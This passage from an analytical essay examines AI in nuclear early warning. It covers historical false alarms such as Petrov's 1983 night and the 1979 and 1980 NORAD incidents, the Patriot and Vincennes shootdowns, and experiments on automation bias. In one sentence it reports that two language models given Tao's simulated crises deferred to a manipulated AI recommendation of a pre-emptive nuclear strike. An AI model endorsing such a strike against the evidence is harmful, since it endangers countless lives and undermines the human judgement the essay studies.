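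AI can also remove independence that already exists. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese military research on models that merge measurements from several sensors into one verdict. Merging dampens the noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails. But an officer who receives only the verdict cannot tell whether satellites and radars both detected a missile or whether a strong signal from one outweighed the absence of a signal from the other. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a dual phenomenology safeguard, though they infer this mainly from technical papers and doctrine and say high confidence is impossible. A system could keep both benefits of merging while showing officers a separate assessment for each type of sensor and treating the merged verdict as advice.

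### Calm and crisis

In a grave crisis, the chance of attack before any alarm might be 1 in 100. A single satellite alarm then raises that to 91 per cent, the same as two independent alarms would in calm times. The difference comes from the judgement about the political situation, not from a better sensor.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model accidental war between the United States and Russia. They assume that both countries want evidence from both satellites and radars in normal times but may act on one kind of sensor in a crisis. Neither government has confirmed such a rule. Bayes' rule gives the practice some support, since less sensor evidence is needed when an attack was already likely before the warning.

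Nobody measured the 1 in 100 figure. If the true figure was 1 in 10,000, leaders who thought the alarm was 91 per cent likely to be real should have put the chance at 9 per cent, and better sensors would not correct their error. Crises also bring military exercises, jamming and unusual force movements, so the peacetime false-alarm rate may not hold either.

Even the peacetime figures are uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a detection technology's false-alarm rate as an example of an uncertainty that experiments can reduce but may not yet have reduced. Officials can still calculate the probability of an attack using a range of base rates. If the result varies from 9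 to 91 per cent, the alarm has not settled whether an attack is under way, and someone on the call should say so.

How to respond to a given probability of attack depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models intelligence analysts' choice of when to warn as a balance between false alerts and missed attacks, given how long the response takes. By a similar rule, a launch is justified only if the odds of attack exceed the harm of launching by mistake divided by the harm of waiting by mistake. If leaders consider a mistaken launch 99 times as bad as waiting and losing the silo-based missiles, they should not launch unless the odds exceed 99 to 1, a probability of 99 per cent, so a 91 per cent warning would not be enough. But sending bomber crews to their aircraft does little harm and can be reversed, so even a 1 per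 cent warning might justify it.

### The exercise data of 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. Software that simulated an attack had somehow entered the live warning display. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles.

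Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check the display against satellite and radar data that reached them directly. They noticed within a minute that something was wrong, according to a memo from defense secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded with Odom's covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Participants in an emergency conference, one level below the kind that includes the president, judged the warning false in under six minutes. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters had taken off by then or did so soon afterwards, and that the president's airborne command post also took off, without the president.

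This case belongs in the table's last column because the alarm looked convincing, but independent sensors that should have detected the missiles had not.

Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the exercise as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains all the data a real attack would produce. He thinks rejecting that classification required a person who could look beyond the sensor data. Brown's account supports only part of this. An AI that received its data through NORAD's contaminated computer would very likely have failed. But the officers needed only the sensor data, obtained through a connection that bypassed that computer, and engineers could give an AI the same connection.

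The events of 3 June 1980 also make the officers' success in 1979 look less dependable. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs that night from declassified documents. A cheap faulty chip was putting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. It then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. Direct sensor data showed no attack, and NORAD repeatedly gave the same assessment. Yet 24 minutes into the incident, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a more senior conference, which took another eight minutes to end.

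Podvig finds no reasonable explanation for the delay. The displays did not match each other or the sensors, and the officers had plenty of experience with harmless alarms. American crews held 1,500 to 2,000 low-level missile conferences a year in 1979 and 1980. They judged fewer than 100 a year to involve a possible threat to North America, and none was an attack.

Higher up, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had much less to go on. He took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 incoming missiles, then another reporting 2,200. By former defense secretary Robert Gates's account, he was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with June 1980, when the first false display appeared at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.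 The time of the calls fits June better. In either case, the second call could easily have seemed to confirm the first, although both figures came from the same faulty system.

Brown took the 1979 incident as reassurance that people could override a computer's mistakes. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the result might have been worse if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm, or if relations had been tense enough to make officials nervous. The worked example supports his argument. With a 1 in 100 base rate, a satellite alarm that independent radars fail to confirm still leaves a 9 per cent chance of attack, which is a high risk to dismiss with only six minutes to decide.

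### Petrov and the satellites in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was checking warnings from Soviet satellites. His screens showed an American missile launch and then four more. They showed the reliability of the alert as "highest", he told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* (2013).

Sunlight probably caused the alarm. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated that a line from the satellite through a missile base in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun when the alarm sounded. High clouds near the base could have reflected enough infrared light to resemble the plumes of rising missiles.

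All five reported launches came from a single satellite looking towards the sun. If sunlight caused all five reports, together they were little stronger evidence than one. Petrov recalled that the signal had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and that the strength and clarity of the alert made him suspicious. If those checks all relied on the same misleading light, passing all of them was little better evidence than passing one.

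He also doubted the warning because the satellite system was new and his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike. "Political relations with the United States couldn't have been any worse", he recalled in the Sun Journal, but he thought that anyone launching such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". Poor relations made an attack seem more likely to him, but this one seemed very unlikely because it didn't fit the strategy he expected from the Americans.

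The number of missiles detected might affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose one in 1,000 real attacks would begin with only five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A count that low is then 500 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. Dividing the invented system's likelihood ratio of 990 by 500 leaves about 2, so the alarm only about doubles the odds of an attack.

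Petrov also knew that radar operators had detected no missiles, which Depp and Scharre count among his reasons for doubt. This was probably weak evidence. By Forden and colleagues' figures, ground radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so the radars could not have detected a real attack for about the first 15 minutes. According to Russia Matters, a website on US-Russian relations, Petrov had ten minutes to decide. He remembered no fixed limit, only that every second he delayed left his leaders less time.

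He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He became sure he was right only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had arrived. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields from a second angle. This made the two views partly independent, because a reflection could not affect both at once.

Thirty years later, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. If he thought the same at the time, he told his superiors that the alarm was false when he believed it might well be true. That may have been wise, given the consequences of a mistaken launch, but a calibrated report would have said that he doubted the alarm, explained why, and left his superiors to weigh the risk.

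### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It resembled an American Trident missile. Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, says its path suggested a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The small number of missiles had reassured Petrov, but it was less reassuring here because one might be enough to blind the radars.

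The radar had correctly detected a climbing rocket, and more radars, however many, would only have confirmed it. The mistake was about the rocket's purpose, since American and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. To correct that mistake, the officers needed evidence that would distinguish a scientific launch from an attack.

The Norwegian foreign ministry had provided such evidence by announcing the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew never received the message, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That message could have helped the officers more than a second sensor. Without it, they had to wait until the rocket's path showed that it was heading for Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and not for Russia.

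The accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) differ on how long this took and how far the alarm went. Several say officers understood the mistake within minutes, while a Russian newspaper reports that people who were present remembered a crisis of about half an hour. Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. One American author called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Podvig rates it "3 out of 10". He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day.

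Podvig's version seems more likely. The officers he spoke to knew the system, and a president whose army was struggling in Chechnya had reason to remind the world of his nuclear weapons. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believes the alert did reach the briefcase but adds that it reportedly never reached the launch crews. In his PONARS Eurasia memo, *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, he uses the incident to argue that Russia had no system that would launch automatically on warning.

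### What Petrov's decision proves

Messmer writes that Petrov "saved the world from inadvertent nuclear escalation", and the BBC says that a retaliatory strike would have been almost certain in the climate of 1983. Podvig disagrees. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Whatever Petrov did, the alert went automatically to several higher command centres that could also have recognised the error. At worst, he says, Soviet leaders would have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving that order.

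This account is better than the popular one because it explains the procedure between the alarm and a missile launch, but it isn't conclusive. In 2000, Podvig and his co-authors wrote that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear, and even a preliminary command would have been dangerous in such a tense year. Petrov probably spared his superiors a tense fifteen minutes, and he may have prevented something much worse.

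Depp and Scharre argue more modestly that Petrov understood context that automated systems often miss. They are right, but some of that understanding would have been easy to automate. A programmer could have programmed the Soviet computers to treat a warning of only five missiles as suspect. It would have been harder to encode Petrov's knowledge that the satellites were new and unreliable, or to guard against a reflection that the designers had not foreseen.

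His rule of judging a warning by the number of missiles would also have failed on other nights. The false alarm of 1979 showed hundreds of missiles, as would be expected in a real attack, and the displays in June 1980 showed as many as 2,020. An officer who trusted warnings of large attacks and doubted warnings of small ones would have believed both. The officers who rejected the 1979 alarm did so by checking other sensors.

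Another objection is that the surviving cases are a selected sample. If an officer had believed a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, few people would be left to write about it. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that survivors can learn "basically zero" about such risks from their own survival. That goes too far. It would hold if every officer's mistake led to war, but if Podvig is right about the layers above Petrov, most mistakes at his level would leave everyone alive and might well appear in the archives.

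The record includes poor judgement as well as good. On 6 June 1980, three days after the faulty chip's first serious alarm, the same fault returned and SAC again sent crews to their aircraft, although officers by then knew that the system was producing false messages. SAC kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended. The more one believes that Petrov alone prevented a war, the less his case can show about how officers usually behave, because a wrong decision in such a case would have left no witnesses.

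Secrecy distorts the sample further. Bennett notes that the list of known close calls is incomplete because files remain classified, and that the true number is presumably higher.

Historians have drawn opposite lessons from past cases. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge were, with rare exceptions, prudent and careful. Twelve safe endings are weaker evidence of low risk than they sound. If each incident had carried a one in ten chance of war, all twelve would still have ended safely 28 per cent of the time, assuming for simplicity that the chances were independent. Tertrais's detailed evidence about how officials behaved is more useful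 than the number of safe endings.

Petrov believed that a colleague in his place would have raised the alarm. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others "were taught to give and obey orders". Nobody can check this, and he was hardly a neutral witness. But if he was right, the case supports relying on Petrov's judgement more than on human judgement in general, and a military that wants his kind of scepticism has to select and train for it. Podvig suggests that the American crews of 1980 might have done better with a checklist that included the option "I don't trust this thing". Experiments, including some that researchers have modelled on Petrov's night, can test how often ordinary people would choose that option.

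## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Petrov doubted his computer and was right, but another officer might doubt a computer that is correct, and the two situations could feel identical at the time. Experiments and several fatal military accidents give some idea of when people trust machines too much or too little, although both kinds of evidence are harder to interpret than most summaries suggest.

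### Defining the two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it deserves belief. Any piece of advice from a machine can lead to one of four outcomes:

| | Officers follow the advice | Officers reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use: they stand down because the system has correctly recognised a space launch | Possible algorithm aversion: they treat the space launch as an attack anyway |
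| The advice is wrong | Possible automation bias: they report an attack because the system has mistaken sunlight for missiles | Correct rejection: they report a false alarm |

The errors are described only as "possible" because a bad outcome does not prove bad judgement. Suppose a system is right 95 per cent of the time, while an officer working alone is right 70 per cent of the time and cannot check the system. The officer should always follow the system's advice, even though it will be wrong one time in twenty. Following wrong advice in those cases does not show bias. It would be automation bias if the system's record did not justify that much trust, or if the officer ignored available evidence against the advice.

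Complete deference to a machine is sometimes correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer is more trustworthy at that moment than even an elite pilot. The Navy has many launches to judge by, but no state has a comparable record for an AI that assesses nuclear attacks.

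Both automation bias and algorithm aversion could contribute to a mistaken nuclear launch. Officers might believe a false alarm, or disbelieve a system that correctly reports no attack. Telling them to distrust machines would reduce the first danger but increase the second.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides automation bias into errors of commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on an incorrect output, such as a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when a crew overlooks a missile that the software did not flag.

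Errors of omission would be very hard to discover in early warning. The hypothetical satellite system in the Bayes' rule example misses 1 per cent of attacks. If an attack occurs in one of every 100,000 periods, it would miss an attack about once in ten million periods. A crew could go a whole career without checking the underlying data and never find out that this was dangerous.

### Why reliable systems encourage over-reliance

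People check a machine less when it has always been accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, which seems wasted if every check confirms the machine's output. Occasional failures keep users in the habit of checking and show them what a failure looks like.

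People can rely too heavily on an automated system even when they know its limits. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot, which still required the driver's attention. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits", he wrote, explaining that he had been absorbed in emails and calls. He acknowledged in the same message that this was not a recommended use.

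When automation is reliable for a long time, people can also lose the skills they need when it fails. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off after ice disrupted the speed measurements, and the crew stalled the aircraft despite repeated stall warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a concern after the crash that pilots had become too dependent on automation because they rarely had to take over in difficult conditions. Crews in warning centres could lose skills in a similar way. Around 1980, American crews dismissed well over a thousand harmless events a year. Software that filtered these out would save them a great deal of work but also take away most of their practice.

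A more accurate system can be safer even if its users become complacent, as long as fewer errors get through overall. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and its users catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes 10 errors, but its users have grown complacent and catch 2, so 8 get through. The better system is safer, even though its users miss 80 per cent of errors instead of 20 per cent. But if it had made 50 errors and its users had still missed 80 per cent, 40 would have got through, twice as many as with the original system.

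This matters for the kind of accident ceiling that Saltini and Pan propose. Analysts who multiply a machine's error rate by a fixed human error rate will underestimate the risk if they measured the human rate among people using a less reliable machine.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. A psychologist who worked on the system wrote for the think tank CNAS (2017) that it was among the first American weapons that could apply lethal force with minimal direct human oversight. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless someone intervenes. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats, but an operator must start each engagement.

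On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the Americans had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its rules for self-defence. One contributory factor he listed was the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, which should have answered the battery's coded challenge. Another person died in a second Patriot misidentification.

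Patriot's display showed the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icons did not show the evidence for those conclusions, although operators who identified targets manually could consider a contact's location, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the engagement of a wrongly identified target, which was an error of commission.

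It is less clear whether the operators were personally biased, because the Army had taught them to rely on the machine. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training relied on rote drills. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason for confidence. A later study described a habit of "trusting the system without question".

In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that exercises and tests in the region had already shown "too many points of failure" in identifying aircraft, and recommended that crews operate Patriot manually. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, attributed the friendly fire accidents to a series of human and machine failures. SpaceNews reported the panel's conclusion that Patriot had too much autonomy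 and that its operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that when procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers rather than automation bias in the operator. By that standard, the Patriot case is a strong example of organisational over-reliance but a weaker one of individual bias, because the crews thought a missile was heading for their own radar and had very little time to respond. The case also complicates Kahn's argument that militaries are unusually well placed to prevent over-reliance because they control training and procedures. The Army used that control to make its crews more deferential to the system.

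### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system. The cruiser was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

Writers on automation often present the case as the opposite of Patriot. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go further, saying the crew rejected a correct identification.

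The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts both accounts on the identification. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable" of identifying the type of aircraft. One operator first entered the contact as "unknown-assumed enemy", and another later labelled it an F-14 fighter. However, the ship's recordings show that the equipment did hold evidence that conflicted with what officers told the captain:

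| Evidence | What Aegis recorded | What officers reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A continuous climb to about 13,000 feet | A descent, first reported 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire |
| Transponder code | Only a Mode III code, which civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can use too | A Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 |

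The military code appeared briefly on a separate device. Its operator had selected the airliner but left the device's range setting on the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

Investigators could not fully explain why an officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending when his console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already believe. The captain's main air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them", he said of his colleagues. The captain was watching a large screen that could not display altitude, and he had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

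The investigators thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. That gives the algorithm-aversion reading some support, since more reliance on the machine could have saved the passengers. But algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output, and the officers believed one another without looking at the computer's altitude reading. The published findings do not describe anyone seeing the correct altitude and deciding that the computer was wrong.

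In *The Fog of War*, the US Navy historian Cox (2018) writes that the captain asked about the contact by its computer-generated track number, 4474, after the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. The reply that 4474 was descending at 450 knots therefore described the jet, not the airliner. The investigators' timeline partly fits this account, recording that about two minutes before the launch an operator briefly called up 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. However, the investigators ruled out one kind of mix-up between tracks on the ships' data link. If Cox is right, the crew's mistake came partly from relying on a label that the computer had changed.

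The frigate USS Sides was also tracking the aircraft. Cox writes that the frigate's captain concluded the aircraft was a civilian airliner but did not pass this on, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture. He was right about the aircraft, and his trust in the more advanced system is closer to automation bias than anything on the Vincennes was to algorithm aversion.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

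Accidents show what can happen but not how often, which experiments can help estimate. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, except in about one round in nine, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

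Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. They suggest that novices are wary of AI, people with some familiarity trust it too much, and experienced people come closest to the right level of trust.

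The curve alone does not prove this, because switching measures reliance, not error. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly during practice. When AI advice led them to switch, those with little AI background were correcting a mistake only about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with a lot. However, the sample included few real experts, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

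Participants also did poorly in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from an adviser they are told has been extensively tested. Much of the switching was probably sensible given what participants knew, even though the advice was right only about half the time.

People followed the human analyst more often than the AI when both were described as extensively tested, but they followed the AI more often when both were described as still in training. They seem to have expected a partly trained AI to be better than a partly trained person.

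### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Public (2022) | Cadets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched after advice from any adviser | 23% | 14% |
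| Switched when the adviser was extensively tested* | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in training* | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

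*\*These rows use a different set of switching rates, which average 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for cadets. The paper does not explain why they are only about half the rates in the row above them.*

The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. The cadets calibrated their reliance as people should when a label is the only evidence of quality. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the same habit would leave cadets open to false assurances about testing.

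When the AI's advice was wrong, the public followed it more than twice as often as the cadets did, in about 18 per cent of answers compared with about 8 per cent. The headline rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their 8 per cent rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 12 per cent.

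The aversion figures are much less reliable, because they appear to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. The public completed 7,020 rounds, half of them the easier kind. AI gave advice in about 45 per cent of those easier rounds, or roughly 1,580. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it must include those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A person who chose correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

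If cadets' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, about 38 of their 44 percentage points of measured aversion would come from people who already had the right answer, leaving about 6 points of real rejection. The ratio of aversion to bias among cadets would then fall from about eleven to one to about three to two. The same rough calculation leaves about 19 points of real rejection for the public. The true figures may differ, since the test rounds were harder than the practice rounds. But the cadets may well have been less averse to AI than the public, whereas Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found no difference.

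They suggest that military education and AI training helped the cadets avoid automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, so they needed advice less. The gap in automation bias persisted even after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences. However, AI background did not itself predict who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the theory that knowledge of AI protects people.

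The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that the gap matters little because the task does not depend on knowledge of technology. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to the wider use of AI tools since 2022. Civilian students might also have become more careful with AI advice over the same period. Surveying civilian students and cadets at the same time could separate the effect of West Point from the effect of three more years of exposure to chatbots.

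### A simulated nuclear crisis

Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, tested the same problem in a nuclear setting. The 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

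One group worked without AI. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had manipulated the outputs. In the four practice crises, the AI was reliable throughout for one of these groups and made one obvious mistake for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI reported a 67 per cent chance of attack and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

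Among participants whose AI had always been right, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. If the groups add up to 113 people, these percentages correspond to 11 of 35, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the launch rate in the first group alone runs from about 19 to 48 per cent.

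"Automation bias" fits this behaviour better than it fits much of the switching in the aircraft studies. These participants could read all the evidence the AI had supposedly used, and that evidence pointed the other way. Four correct forecasts are also a short record, since coin tosses would get four yes-or-no outcomes right one time in sixteen.

The AI seems to have influenced decisions mainly by changing how likely people thought an attack was. Across the five crises, participants tended to launch once they put the chance of attack above about 61 per cent, so anyone who accepted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent was already above that threshold. Sixty-one per cent is a very low threshold for starting a nuclear war, and three people apparently launched with no AI advice and little sign of danger. Both suggest that some participants did not treat the decision as they would a real one.

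Showing participants a failure seems to have stopped them from over-relying on the AI, so it is a promising training method. But the final crisis tested only their response to wrong advice, so Tao's results cannot show whether they had learned to judge the AI or just to ignore it. If they would also have ignored a correct warning, the training had replaced automation bias with algorithm aversion. This is a real risk, because earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn found that a failure makes people trust even a normally very reliable system less.

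The study also had no group with a human adviser, as Tao acknowledges. A human analyst with the same perfect record might have persuaded just as many people to launch. The aircraft experiments make this plausible, since the nine-country public followed well-tested humans more readily than well-tested AI. The thesis therefore provides good evidence that people can defer to an adviser with a good record against the evidence in front of them, but not that they do so because the adviser is a machine. (Tao also gave the crises to two language models, which deferred to the AI's advice as well.)

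### Would officials defer more or less in a real crisis?

None of these experiments tested senior officials. In Tao's study, 68 per cent of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. The cadets will become junior officers, and they received a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points for taking part. Horowitz and Kahn note that relatively low-level personnel, not people in the White House, would identify aircraft. Their results are therefore more relevant to warning crews and analysts than to a president. All three studies tested only errors of commission, so they provide no evidence about attacks or faults that people miss because a system gives no warning.

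Research on serving personnel is more limited. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They also cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but had conservative views about how to use and oversee it. These findings concern attitudes, and people may behave differently during a real alert.

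Tao gives several reasons to expect less deference to AI in a real crisis. If people follow a machine to save effort, they may work harder when millions of lives depend on the answer. Senior officials may also be more sceptical of AI than the volunteers were, or more willing to think a problem through. They may also be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons.

There are equally good reasons to expect more. Stress, complexity and time pressure can impair judgement. A real system might combine thousands of indicators, too many for anyone to review in the time available, whereas Tao's participants had only 25. Officers might also have worked with the system for years without seeing a serious error, which could build far more trust than four practice rounds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add that officers who know their own limits in a fast-moving battle may rely too much on a machine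 that seems to offer greater accuracy.

The historical cases suggest that high stakes do not guarantee careful checking. The officers on the Vincennes thought their lives were in danger, yet the captain's adviser did not look at the console in front of him. In November 1979 the stakes were far higher, and officers compared the false attack display with direct sensor data within a minute. Workload may explain the difference better than the stakes do. The officers in 1979 were not fighting a battle, while the Vincennes was firing at gunboats and turning sharply at high speed because one of its guns had jammed.

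More time would help, but it might not be enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Post Office managers had plenty of time to investigate and substantial evidence that the software was wrong, but they preferred to believe that hundreds of branch managers were stealing. Psychology was probably only part of the cause, because they also had the institution's reputation to protect. A government that had spent years and billions on a warning system might feel the same pressure.

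Reluctance to use nuclear weapons is probably the strongest safeguard on Tao's list, but it applies mainly to the person who gives the order. A warning officer who accepts an AI assessment is only reporting what the screen shows, and an analyst who repeats it in a briefing is even further from any launch. Over-reliance is therefore most likely among the people who prepare the president's information. Participants in all three experiments knew when their advice came from an AI, but a president might hear an AI assessment from a trusted general without knowing its source, just as the captain of the Vincennes heard about a descending F-14 from officers he had no reason to doubt.

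## When officials cannot see that AI shaped the evidence

A general may pass an assessment to the president without knowing that it came from an AI. A language model may have written it, an analyst may have signed it, and a staff officer may have shortened it before it reached the general.

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what people and machines did to it. Officials need it to decide how far to believe what they read. Suppose a briefing states that an adversary has moved warheads out of storage. If an analyst counted trucks in a satellite photograph, the official can ask how clear the photograph was. If a language model inferred the move from intercepted messages, the official should ask whether the messages mention it, because such models sometimes produce claims that are not in their sources. Without provenance, even an official who is suspicious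 of chatbots will probably give the sentence the trust that analysts' work usually earns if nothing on the page looks machine-written. An official could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a careful human judgement because it reads like machine prose.

### How AI outside the nuclear system can reach a nuclear decision

Most people understand the danger of letting AI launch weapons, and Shanahan thinks governments could rule it out fairly easily. He is more worried about systems that nobody classes as nuclear. His examples include the Pentagon's computer vision programme, Project Maven, and the language models that staff officers use to define a problem or begin planning a mission.

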